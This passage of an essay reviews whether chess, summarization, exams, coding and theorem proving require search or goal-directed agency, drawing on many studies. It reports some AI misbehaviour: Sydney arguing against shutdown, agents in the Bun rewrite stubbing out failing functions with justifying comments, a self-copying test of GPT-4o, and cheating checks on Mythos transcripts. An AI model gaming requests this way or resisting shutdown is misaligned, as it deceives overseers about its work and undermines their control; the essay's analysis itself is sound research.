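Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, while Stockfish at the speed used for the training data had 2713, a lead that predicts a score of about ten points out of eleven. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network rated lower against programs than against humans because people resign lost games which programs play on, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They add that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. A forum post, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, questioned whether people who challenge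 bots are typical players. The researchers replied that their network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, and the post's author withdrew the doubt. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) still uses "master" rather than "grandmaster". Blitz also favours the network, because a human given more time can think further ahead and the network cannot.

When it was winning, the network did not always stick to one plan. Stockfish's data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so the network had no reason to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. It also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch back and forth between winning plans, and it sometimes drew a game it should have won. The researchers addressed this by using Stockfish whenever the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%. The system therefore relied on some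 search, but only to finish games it had nearly won. Sticking to one plan would have fixed the problem, but training data that recorded how far away each checkmate was might also have fixed it.

Rating every legal move and picking the best also compares options by their expected results, though only one move deep. With search switched off, the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, outputs a move in a single pass. In DeepMind's tournament, it did about as well this way as DeepMind's own network (ratings of 2292 and 2299), so even a one-move comparison seems unnecessary for play at that level.

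A larger reservation is that the networks learned from programs that search. DeepMind's learned by copying the judgements of Stockfish, which searches, and Leela's learned from the results of a tree search by an earlier version. *Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that copying a searcher is poor preparation for playing without search, and tries to train a newer Leela network past that stage. These systems show that a player can do without a search program during the game, but not that the skill could have arisen without any search in its history.

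Of the systems DeepMind compared, OpenAI's instruction-tuned language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct depends least on a chess engine. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's move-choosing network without search. Its Lichess rating against programs was 1755, respectable for an amateur but far below the 2299 of DeepMind's largest network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) states that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words.

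### Look-ahead inside the network

Even without a separate search program, a network might learn to look ahead within its own layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in a 15-layer version of Leela's network. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares affect its choice of move.

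"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether the Leela network looks ahead, using positions where doing so helps. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, it keeps about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move.

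The researchers made a copy of each position with one small change, such as an extra piece. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's, which made it less likely that an obvious feature of the board explained the difference. Then they ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. A sharp fall in Leela's confidence in the right move means the square held information needed to find it.

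Doing this in the tenth layer to the square of the player's *next* move, h4 in the example, had an average effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the same intervention on the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37%. The researchers also found one connection, out of about 1.5 million, that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that connection was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

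They also trained a probe, a small program that learns to read information from a network's internal numbers. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe correctly predicted where the player's next move would land in 92% of the puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was right in 15%. The intervention is stronger evidence, because a probe can find information that a network holds but never uses.

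Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions that favour look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied this question in the same network and found signs of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, although the signs of the seventh were faint. In puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it was comparing both. The effects varied widely with the type of position, and the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct influence. This is odd for a search like Deep Blue's, which depends heavily on those replies, though Jenner and colleagues note that the reply was usually obvious in their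 puzzles.

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network favours the right move partway through its layers and then outputs a different one. It attributes these failures to learned habits that override the look-ahead.

DeepMind's network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so Jenner and colleagues think it may look ahead too. Ruoss and colleagues found that small networks with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 40.5% for networks of the same size with 4 layers, and that the benefit levelled off at about 16 layers. Both look-ahead and recognizing complicated patterns would need multiple layers, so this result doesn't establish that the networks look ahead.

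The claim that chess requires search is worth assessing because Yudkowsky treats hard problems as searches for high-scoring options. Hofstadter never made this claim, and he and Hearst expected look-ahead to fall short. For internal search, the claim **cannot be scored**, because the best candidates for a counterexample seem to do some searching of their own, and nobody has established how much of their strength depends on it.

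The narrower claim that chess requires a separate search program is **refuted** at master level in blitz but **upheld so far** for the very best play. Stockfish and the full Leela engine both search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* lists them at 3652 and 3444 on a computer rating scale in April 2026. In DeepMind's tournament, switching on a modest search raised Leela's rating from 2292 to 2858.

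## Summarizing documents and passing exams

In his chess forecast, Hofstadter named a feat, a level of play and a kind of agency. No similar published forecast is known for summarizing a document or passing an exam. The most familiar older claim about language is that understanding it fully is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine that could do it could do everything else human intelligence can. That claim is about difficulty and doesn't mention goals. Someone who believed it, and who also agreed with Yudkowsky that solving problems and pursuing goals share most of their machinery, should have expected a first-rate summarizer to be a capable agent. But nobody seems to have drawn that conclusion in print before language models could summarize. The verdict for both feats is therefore **never actually claimed**, unless an overlooked forecast turns up.

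In April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, JP Addison wrote in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* that AI systems had become very general but were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who, looking back, "would have expected agency to be necessary to get this much general capability". In a later comment, Addison allowed that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock, but considered it much less agentic than one would expect of an AI that can pass the LSAT. The evidence was that evaluators had to coax and prod GPT-4 into doing things that a system with rudimentary agency would have done anyway. By agency, Addison seems to have meant something close to persistent pursuit.

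Another commenter, Habryka, thought "extremely non-agentic" was too strong, because the models predict what humans write and humans are fairly agentic. Habryka added that many people had had conversations in which Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's chatbot, tried to talk them out of shutting it down. These conversations show that a model can write the part of a character who fears shutdown, but they are weaker evidence that it can carry out an errand, which was what Addison had in mind.

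One person's recollection is weak evidence of how many others expected the same. In December 2023 the computer scientist Aaronson asked readers of *On being wrong about AI* whether they had foreseen the boom in generative AI. One of them, Shmi, called language models "uncaring erudites" without goals or drives, and knew of nobody who had predicted them. But Ernest Davis, who had doubted Hofstadter's chess forecast in 1979, replied only that he had not foreseen the boom in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin wrote that the learning theory of 2010 had seemed to rule out such progress. Davis and Belkin were surprised by how much the models could do, and neither mentioned agency.

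### Summaries of news and posts

Summarizing is still a useful test of the general arguments. Yudkowsky argued that a machine needs goals to decide which observations matter, and a summarizer has to decide what matters in a text.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared ten language models on 200 articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC. Three raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether each summary was faithful to its article and marked its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. They gave these average scores for the CNN and Daily Mail articles:

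| Source of the summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-3, given only an instruction | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Base GPT-3, given five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, given only an instruction | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| Highlights published with the articles | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |

The base model did badly when given only an instruction. It wrongly called a £140,000 handbag the most expensive in the world when summarizing an article about it, then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?", as base models often do. Five articles with their summaries were enough to show the model what kind of text to continue. Reading examples does not change the network, so the model must already have had most of the ability to summarize.

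On the BBC articles, the poor example summaries did some harm. Raters found only 37% of the BBC's own summaries faithful to the text the models saw. With five of these as examples, base GPT-3's summaries were faithful 69% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model's rate fell from 97% to 77%. Both models apparently imitated the inaccuracy as part of the task.

To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarize articles in about 50 words. Annotators then saw 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and overall they liked the writers' and the instruction-tuned model's equally well. They hardly agreed about individual pairs, so many of their choices were probably a matter of taste. The model also stayed much closer to the article, copying 12 words in a row on average, while the writers copied two. The base model was not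 included in this comparison, but its ratings with five examples were only slightly below the instruction-tuned model's.

Zhang and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had tuned the better model, so their results don't show whether reward contributed anything. An earlier experiment at OpenAI is more informative. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used 123,169 posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a short summary by the person who had posted it. They first trained a model to imitate these summaries. Then they hired people to say which of two summaries of the same post was better, collected about 65,000 such judgements, and trained a reward model to give every summary a score that predicts them:

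chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model expects people to prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward in the reinforcement learning that followed was this score, less a deduction for drifting away from the model that only imitated:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the imitating model)

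The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Some penalty is necessary because the score only estimates what people like. As the researchers let the model drift further, people liked its summaries more at first, then less, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

People preferred the imitating model's summaries to the posters' own in 43% of comparisons, and those of a reward-trained model a tenth of its size in 61%. Part of this lead came from the reward-trained models writing longer summaries, but after correcting for length, people still preferred the larger reward-trained model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. That model also earned full marks for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for an imitating model of the same size and 23% for the posters. Imitation alone therefore produced summaries roughly as good as the posters', and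 training with reward made them much better. The posters set a modest standard, because they were only adding a line or two to their own messages.

Training on better examples might have worked as well as training with reward. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test this by hiring people to write an equally expensive set of good summaries. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) comes closer. People wrote comments on 100 summaries, and a model used the comments to produce improved versions. In the final step, the researchers simply trained a model to imitate the best of these. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for OpenAI's instruction-tuned model and 19% for base GPT-3. Reward evidently helps a summarizer but isn't necessary for human-level summaries of short texts.

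### Summaries of whole books

A person who summarizes a novel has to keep the purpose in mind for hundreds of pages, so the task seems more likely to need an agent. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement by splitting up the work. Their versions of GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into passages and the model summarized them one by one. The program then joined these summaries into longer texts, had the model summarize those, and repeated the process until one summary was left. During training, the model was rewarded for each small summary separately, and the quality of the final summary did not affect the reward. The model therefore never had to pursue a goal beyond the text in front of it, because the program kept the task going until the book was summarized.

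The results were good for 2021 but, on average, well below human level. The researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. For each book, two people each read it, wrote a summary and marked the other summaries out of seven. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries got a six and over 15% got a five, marks that human summaries also sometimes received.

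At the largest model size, reward training clearly beat imitation. The highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* from an imitation-trained model introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is. The highest-rated summary from a reward-trained model is a coherent account of Obama's presidency. The reward-trained models had used far more data, so Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test on single passages with a smaller model. Training on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons gave better summaries than training on 20,000 examples, and making a comparison took people a third as long as writing an example.

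Many of the errors arose because the model read the text in pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model could also miss a theme built from small hints if each hint was too minor to be included in the first round of summaries. Even the better summaries often read like lists of events.

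By 2026 a model could take in a whole novel at once. In June of that year Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens and using its own notes to improve its work. That description is about long tasks in general and includes no error rate for summaries. A model with the entire chapter in view doesn't need to guess what kind of hand the man wants. It can still miss a scattered hint or state something that is not in the book, because more context removes only the errors caused by missing context. Developers also train such models on outcomes, so a good summary from one of them would not show that a less agentic system could write it.

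### GPT-4 with and without reward training

OpenAI ran a much cleaner experiment on exams. It gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model of GPT-4 and to the version further trained on human feedback. The prompt looked like an answer key, with several solved problems, each with an explanation and the letter of the right answer, followed by a new problem and the opening of its explanation. The model wrote the rest of the explanation and ended with a letter. For a base model, this is ordinary text continuation, which doesn't require a goal of passing the exam.

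The two versions' averages, as mentioned earlier, were almost the same. These are some of the individual results from the *GPT-4 Technical Report*:

| Exam, multiple-choice part | Base model | After human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

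The base model did better on 15 of the 28 exams. Many of the differences are small. On AP Microeconomics, for example, the base model got four more of the 30 multiple-choice questions right. On the LSAT, the exam in Addison's remark, it got five fewer right out of 100.

This experiment isolates the effect of reward more directly than any other on these feats, since the network and the questions were the same and only the later training differed. If Addison had published the expectation beforehand, this result would have refuted it for persistent pursuit, at least for multiple-choice exams, along with any claim that such exams require training on outcomes. For internal search, the claim **cannot be scored**, because the model may compare the possible answers somewhere in its layers, and it writes out an explanation before it chooses.

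GPT-4's ability was also uneven. Even after training on human feedback, it scored only two out of five on both AP English exams and 30 out of 150 on AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils. *Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024) tested it on the LSAT's logic games, which are puzzles such as working out the order in which people may sit under a list of rules. GPT-4 did poorly when it reasoned step by step in a single attempt, but on a smaller set of games it reached 70% once Malik had it review and revise its errors. Going back helps because one early mistake in such a puzzle can make every later step wrong. As with the books, a person designed the procedure that made the model return to the task.

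A later paper, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), gives a rough estimate of how much deliberation adds. It covers eight reasoning models and documents the first perfect score by a language model on an officially released LSAT. Removing the phase in which a model thinks before it answers lowered the best models' accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly in logical reasoning. So the last few points may well depend on something like deliberate search, while most of the score does not. The experiment is less clean than OpenAI's, because a reasoning model keeps the effects of its training on outcomes even when it answers at once.

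### Objections to the exam scores

GPT-4's most famous exam result was less impressive than it first looked. It scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez disputed the percentile in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it, who tend to score lower (Live Science, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). Martínez estimated that among first-time candidates GPT-4 would be at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays (quoted in Boing Boing, *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all*, 2024). He also argued that the exam is closed-book for humans but effectively open-book for GPT-4, which has much of its training text distilled in its parameters.

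The correction changes GPT-4's rank among the candidates but not its score, so the model still passed. Whether a system without persistent goals did brilliantly or only averagely on the bar exam matters little to the question about agency, because nobody had named a percentile in advance. A more important limit is that the bar result came only from the version trained on human feedback.

A more serious objection is that GPT-4 might have read the questions during training. OpenAI checked for this by taking three random 50-character pieces of every question, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and searching the training data for them. It found a match for 39% of the LSAT questions. When OpenAI left these questions out, GPT-4's score rose from 163 to 169, though it should have dropped if the model had been reciting remembered answers. The score rose because the model got 84% of the unmatched questions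 right and only 64% of the matched ones. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did better on matched questions (76%) than on unmatched ones (60%). Most of the other differences were small and went in both directions. The search found no matches for the bar exam.

The check could miss reworded questions, and it could flag a question merely because the passage it quotes is on the internet. OpenAI did not search the much smaller dataset from the human-feedback stage, though that data could not have helped the base model.

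Newly written questions avoid most of these problems. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, GPT-4 took a new economics exam and got full marks on the first question and some others. Another question asked how the economist Bryan Caplan explains why liberal Californians move to conservative Texas. GPT-4 could have read about Caplan's views without having seen the question, as a diligent student would. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* describes a worse performance. In one problem, higher grocery prices cost every family in a town $20, and the task is to work out how many families leave. GPT-4 failed to recognize that this loss lowers what families will pay for housing. Together, the two cases suggest that GPT-4 can do more than recall but fails at some chains of reasoning. It is not obvious that wanting the right answer more would have prevented those failures.

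### Humanity's Last Exam

Existing exams soon became too easy to separate the best models. By early 2025 these models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) therefore presents 2,500 harder questions from experts around the world, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each has a short answer that a computer can mark and a quick internet search will not find. The organizers first tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models got right, so initial scores were bound to be low. The models usually gave their wrong answers with high confidence.

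Scores then rose quickly. All reported results were still below 30% when *Why Language Models Hallucinate* appeared in September 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached 64.7% with tools, according to a web page also called *Humanity's Last Exam*. Models may be closer to a perfect score than these results suggest, because some of the official answers are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, finds that flawed questions distort the reported scores. It also cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

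Because the score was achieved "with tools", it shows something different about agency. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, and write and run programs. It condensed its working text each time the text grew by 50,000 tokens, and could continue up to a total of 3 million. To keep it from looking up the answers, the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked all the transcripts for signs of cheating. A system like this is an agent, because it can spend a long time on one question and look for another source when the first is useless.

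Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the exam without tools, about 8 points lower than with them, so most of its score did not depend on the ability to act on the world. But even without tools, the model was still agentic in some sense, because it reasoned at length before answering, as reinforcement learning trains such models to do. A base model took the LSAT for comparison, but none took this exam.

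## Writing computer programs

A program is right if it does the correct thing when run, so programming looks like work for a system that chooses its output by the results. The best-known forecasts about machines that program don't address whether programming needs such a system, though. In 2012, in his reply about Rubik's Cube, Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to out-plan humanity would have to do original computer science and write its own code. This makes programming a requirement for superb planning, so a reader could accept the argument and still expect a text predictor to write good programs without having goals.

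Yudkowsky returned to code in his 2021 debate with Ngo. He hoped that people who had to use a superintelligence could limit it to designing molecular-scale machines. He put "write AI code for us" in an even more dangerous class, along with detailed modelling of human psychology. When Ngo asked why, he answered that the danger begins when a problem requires a powerful mind to think about subjects that make harmful strategies easy to find. He was ranking dangers and discussing only one special kind of program, so his answer doesn't imply anything about whether a machine needs goals to write a simple program, such as one that sorts a list.

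In the same debate, Yudkowsky made a small concession about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had described two months earlier. He and Ngo were discussing how to recognize a system that has only memorized shallow patterns, and agreed that it should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky wanted to say that a future GPT-4 might learn to work out 27 × 18 and still be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but admitted that Codex had shown the two skills to be "kinda awfully proximal". This conceded that text prediction generalizes further than he would have liked to say, but did not address whether it produces goals.

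A different worry is that a machine that can program will start to improve itself. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) list this among the long-term risks of their own system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. This is a forecast about the skill's consequences, but their history of the field comes closer to a claim about what the skill requires. Most classic methods treated programming as a search for a program that meets every stated condition. Around 1970, for example, researchers turned the conditions into a theorem, had a computer look for a proof, and extracted the program from the proof. Li and colleagues themselves write that generating code for a task "requires searching in the huge structured space of possible programs".

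The record contains one claim about internal search and several about danger. No widely known forecast claimed that a system needs persistent pursuit or goals of its own to write programs.

### Short functions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The task was still to predict the next piece of text. Codex received no reward for writing programs that worked, and it never ran a program during training.

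HumanEval, the test built to measure the result, has 164 small programming problems. People wrote them by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the name of a function and a description of what it should do, often with examples, and the model has to write the rest. The finished function must pass every automated test for that problem, about eight on average. The hardest problems are about as difficult as a simple question in a programming job interview.

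The score is called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues had the model write *n* = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number *c* that passed. They then calculated the chance that a random choice of *k* of these programs includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen programs are failures. Three of the problems show how much the number of attempts matters. Codex's chances of solving them in one attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which would mean 180, 34 and 1 correct programs out of 200:

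| Problem | Correct out of 200 | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 180 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 34 | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| Undo a code that rotates letters in groups of three | 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Average of the three | | 36% | 63% | 83% |

On the whole test, the largest Codex model scored 28.8% with one attempt per problem, 46.8% with ten and about 72% with a hundred. GPT-3, which had no special training on code, scored 0%. A later Codex model scored 47.0% with one attempt and 92.1% with a hundred, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

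The score for a hundred attempts overstates the model's ability, because the tests pick out the right program for it. Chen and colleagues gave a version of Codex extra training on functions known to work. It solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when the tests could choose among a hundred. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. The tests are also too easy to pass. Li and colleagues read a sample of HumanEval solutions that one of their own models had written and that had passed the tests, and found 30% of them wrong.

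Codex, a model that only predicts text, wrote correct functions, sometimes at the first attempt. It plainly wasn't trying to make them work. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs into the code that Codex had to continue, it wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The gap was wider in larger models. One would expect this from a system that continues a text in the style in which it began. A related model, trained to describe code, wrote "I just found this function online", a remark that programmers make.

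Codex did much worse on tasks with several parts. Chen and colleagues made up problems by chaining simple instructions, such as changing a text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each additional instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At a factor of two, five more instructions leave 1/32 of the original rate. A human programmer who can chain two such steps can chain ten, because the procedure is the same and each step is easy to check before starting the next.

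Codex would have refuted any prediction that even short programs need persistent pursuit of a goal or training on outcomes. It also refutes the claim that they need an outer search, since no such search ran when the model wrote one program and stopped. Whether Codex compared possible continuations internally is unknown, so the claim that short programs need hidden internal search cannot be scored. Codex wrote working functions in 2021, but three years later GPT-4o still failed at every attempt to copy itself to a new computer. At this modest level, skill at code and skill at pursuing a goal arrived years apart, but Yudkowsky expected them to arrive together only in much more capable systems.

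### A million attempts at one problem

Programming contests are harder because the competitor has to invent the method. In one example from Li and colleagues, someone typing a given string of letters may press backspace instead of any letter, and the program must decide whether a second given string can result. The problem description gives no hint of how to do this. A neat solution compares the two strings from the end, because each backspace removes both the letter it replaces and the one before it from the result.

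Google DeepMind's AlphaCode solved such problems in four steps:

- A network trained on GitHub code, and then on 13,328 contest problems with human solutions, writes up to a million programs for the new problem. Half are in Python and half in C++. The prompt also names a random technique and difficulty each time, to make the programs more varied.
- A computer runs all of them on the example inputs in the problem statement and throws out those that give a wrong answer, about 99%.
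- Another network invents further inputs. Programs that give the same outputs on all of these go into one group.
- The system submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

Grouping programs by behavior works because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's participation in ten past contests on the website Codeforces, held in December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants each. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, just below the middle of the field. The problems were newer than anything in the training data, and copying whole solutions from that data would have solved none of the problems the researchers checked.

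AlphaCode as a whole does a crude kind of internal search, because it runs each program on the examples and filters out the ones that fail. Deep Blue used the result of one line of play to decide which others it could skip, but AlphaCode's programs have no influence on one another, so a near miss doesn't make the next program any better. When a program fails on an example, AlphaCode discards it instead of looking for the mistake and changing a line, as a human would.

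AlphaCode's results depended heavily on search. Fewer than 1% of the programs gave the right answers even on the examples. When Li and colleagues skipped the filter and submitted ten programs at random, generating more programs did not help. With filtering and grouping, their best model solved 21.0% of one set of problems when it wrote a thousand programs for each, and 34.2% when it wrote a million. The network wrote each program independently of the others, but it would have done badly without the search. AlphaCode is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that contest programming requires search.

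It is a better counterexample to the idea that such problems require training on outcomes. AlphaCode's full training did use some information about results. The network learned from incorrect solutions as well as correct ones, with a label to tell them apart, and part of the training used a method from reinforcement learning called GOLD, which concentrates on solutions the model already finds likely. Li and colleagues measured what each addition contributed in a version with about a billion parameters:

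| Version | 1,000 programs per problem | 1 million programs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token training | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| With three additions unrelated to results | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| With labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| With GOLD as well | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| With grouping as well | 12.2% | 28.4% |

Plain imitation plus a filter solved about a fifth of the problems. The labels and GOLD nearly doubled the success rate when the network could write only a thousand programs, but added less than two percentage points when it could write a million. A large enough search can apparently replace most of the benefit of this kind of training, though it takes a great deal of computing.

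### Agents that run and repair their code

Generating whole programs and discarding the failures becomes impractical as programs grow. Suppose a program has 200 parts and a model gets each part right 90% of the time. The chance that a single attempt gets every part right is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. If tests show which part is wrong and the model can try each part up to three times, it gets each part right 99.9% of the time, and the chance that the whole program is right rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Real errors are less independent than this, and tests often don't show where the fault is, but the example explains why repair matters much more for large programs than for short ones.

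A coding agent makes these repairs by editing files, running the program or its tests, reading the error messages and editing again. It therefore pursues a goal persistently, which Codex did not. Developers can also train a model on outcomes by rewarding it for passing tests, as DeepSeek did with R1.

In May 2025 Microsoft began trying out such an agent, GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, on the core code of .NET, its platform for building and running software. This code is several million lines long, and errors in it would affect very many other programs. Over ten months the agent proposed 878 sets of changes and the project's maintainers accepted 535 (61%), so people were still doing a good part of the filtering.

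### Two rewrites in 2026

In May 2026, AI agents translated the whole of Bun, a large program, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that it consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner, who created Bun, thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, and would never have taken on the job.

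Sumner, who works for Anthropic (which bought Bun in 2025), used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 copies at once. The computing would have cost a customer about $165,000.

Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. None of the translated code worked at first. A program then collected about 16,000 error messages from the Rust compiler and divided them among the agents. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through the failures in Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. In the end, every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, and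 Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped any.

In each round, a fixed loop took a task from a list and gave it to one copy of Claude. Two more copies, told to assume the code was wrong, reviewed it. They saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning. Another copy then made the corrections. In one case the first copy's code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that it would free the same memory twice.

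Sumner wrote little of the code but supervised closely, reading the output for most of the 11 days and changing the loops when something went wrong. Soon after the start, agents that shared a folder began undoing one another's work, and Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he asked for all the parts to compile, some agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders and justified this in long comments. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours the agents had stopped. Codex had copied the bugs in the code around it because it wasn't aiming at working code, whereas these agents were aiming to satisfy the literal wording of Sumner's request.

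The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For instance, a certain kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but its Rust counterpart is left out of the version that users get. In one place, a necessary step was left out with it. The tests missed this because the step still ran in the developers' version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used Bun's Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the installed program.

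GitHub worked more slowly when it used Copilot to move the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports 800,000 lines of Rust and thinks a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists 128 sets of changes, an average of more than 6,000 lines each, with automated tests and human review. The old and new code ran side by side during the move, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of computing. That leaves out the reviewers and the people who wrote the original program.

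In both projects, a coding agent helped rewrite software that coding agents run on. This is a modest version of the self-improvement that Li and colleagues warned about. The agents changed the program around the model, not the model itself, and people chose the project and decided when to release the result. The main gain for Claude Code was that it started about 10% faster on Linux. Neither account suggests that the agents had goals of their own.

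The rewrites are also an unusually favourable case for agents. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and in Bun's case a huge set of tests could check the result. People had made the difficult design decisions years before. Success at rewriting doesn't show that agents can invent a program of the same size, where nobody can write all the tests in advance.

A forecast that large programs need persistent pursuit would be **upheld so far**, since something had to keep returning to the failures until none were left. But that persistence did not have to come from the model. With Codex, a human programmer could supply it by asking for one function after another. In the Bun project, much of it came from the loops, which kept the list of unfinished tasks and gave each copy of Claude a small piece, much as a fixed program had kept GPT-3 summarizing a book to the end. Each agent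 still had to find and repair faults in its piece. Its training on outcomes probably helped, but neither project compared it with a model trained only to imitate. Running such a model in Sumner's loops, with the same reviewers and tests, would show how much of the persistence must come from the model.

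## Proving mathematical theorems

A computer can check a formal proof more strictly than a set of tests can check a program. Mathematics is also the feat that people argued about most directly, before machines could do it, when they debated whether such feats require goals. In a September 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that "Human math is very much about goals", but moments later he allowed that a machine might prove theorems better than any human without being an agent.

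### What Ngo and Yudkowsky claimed

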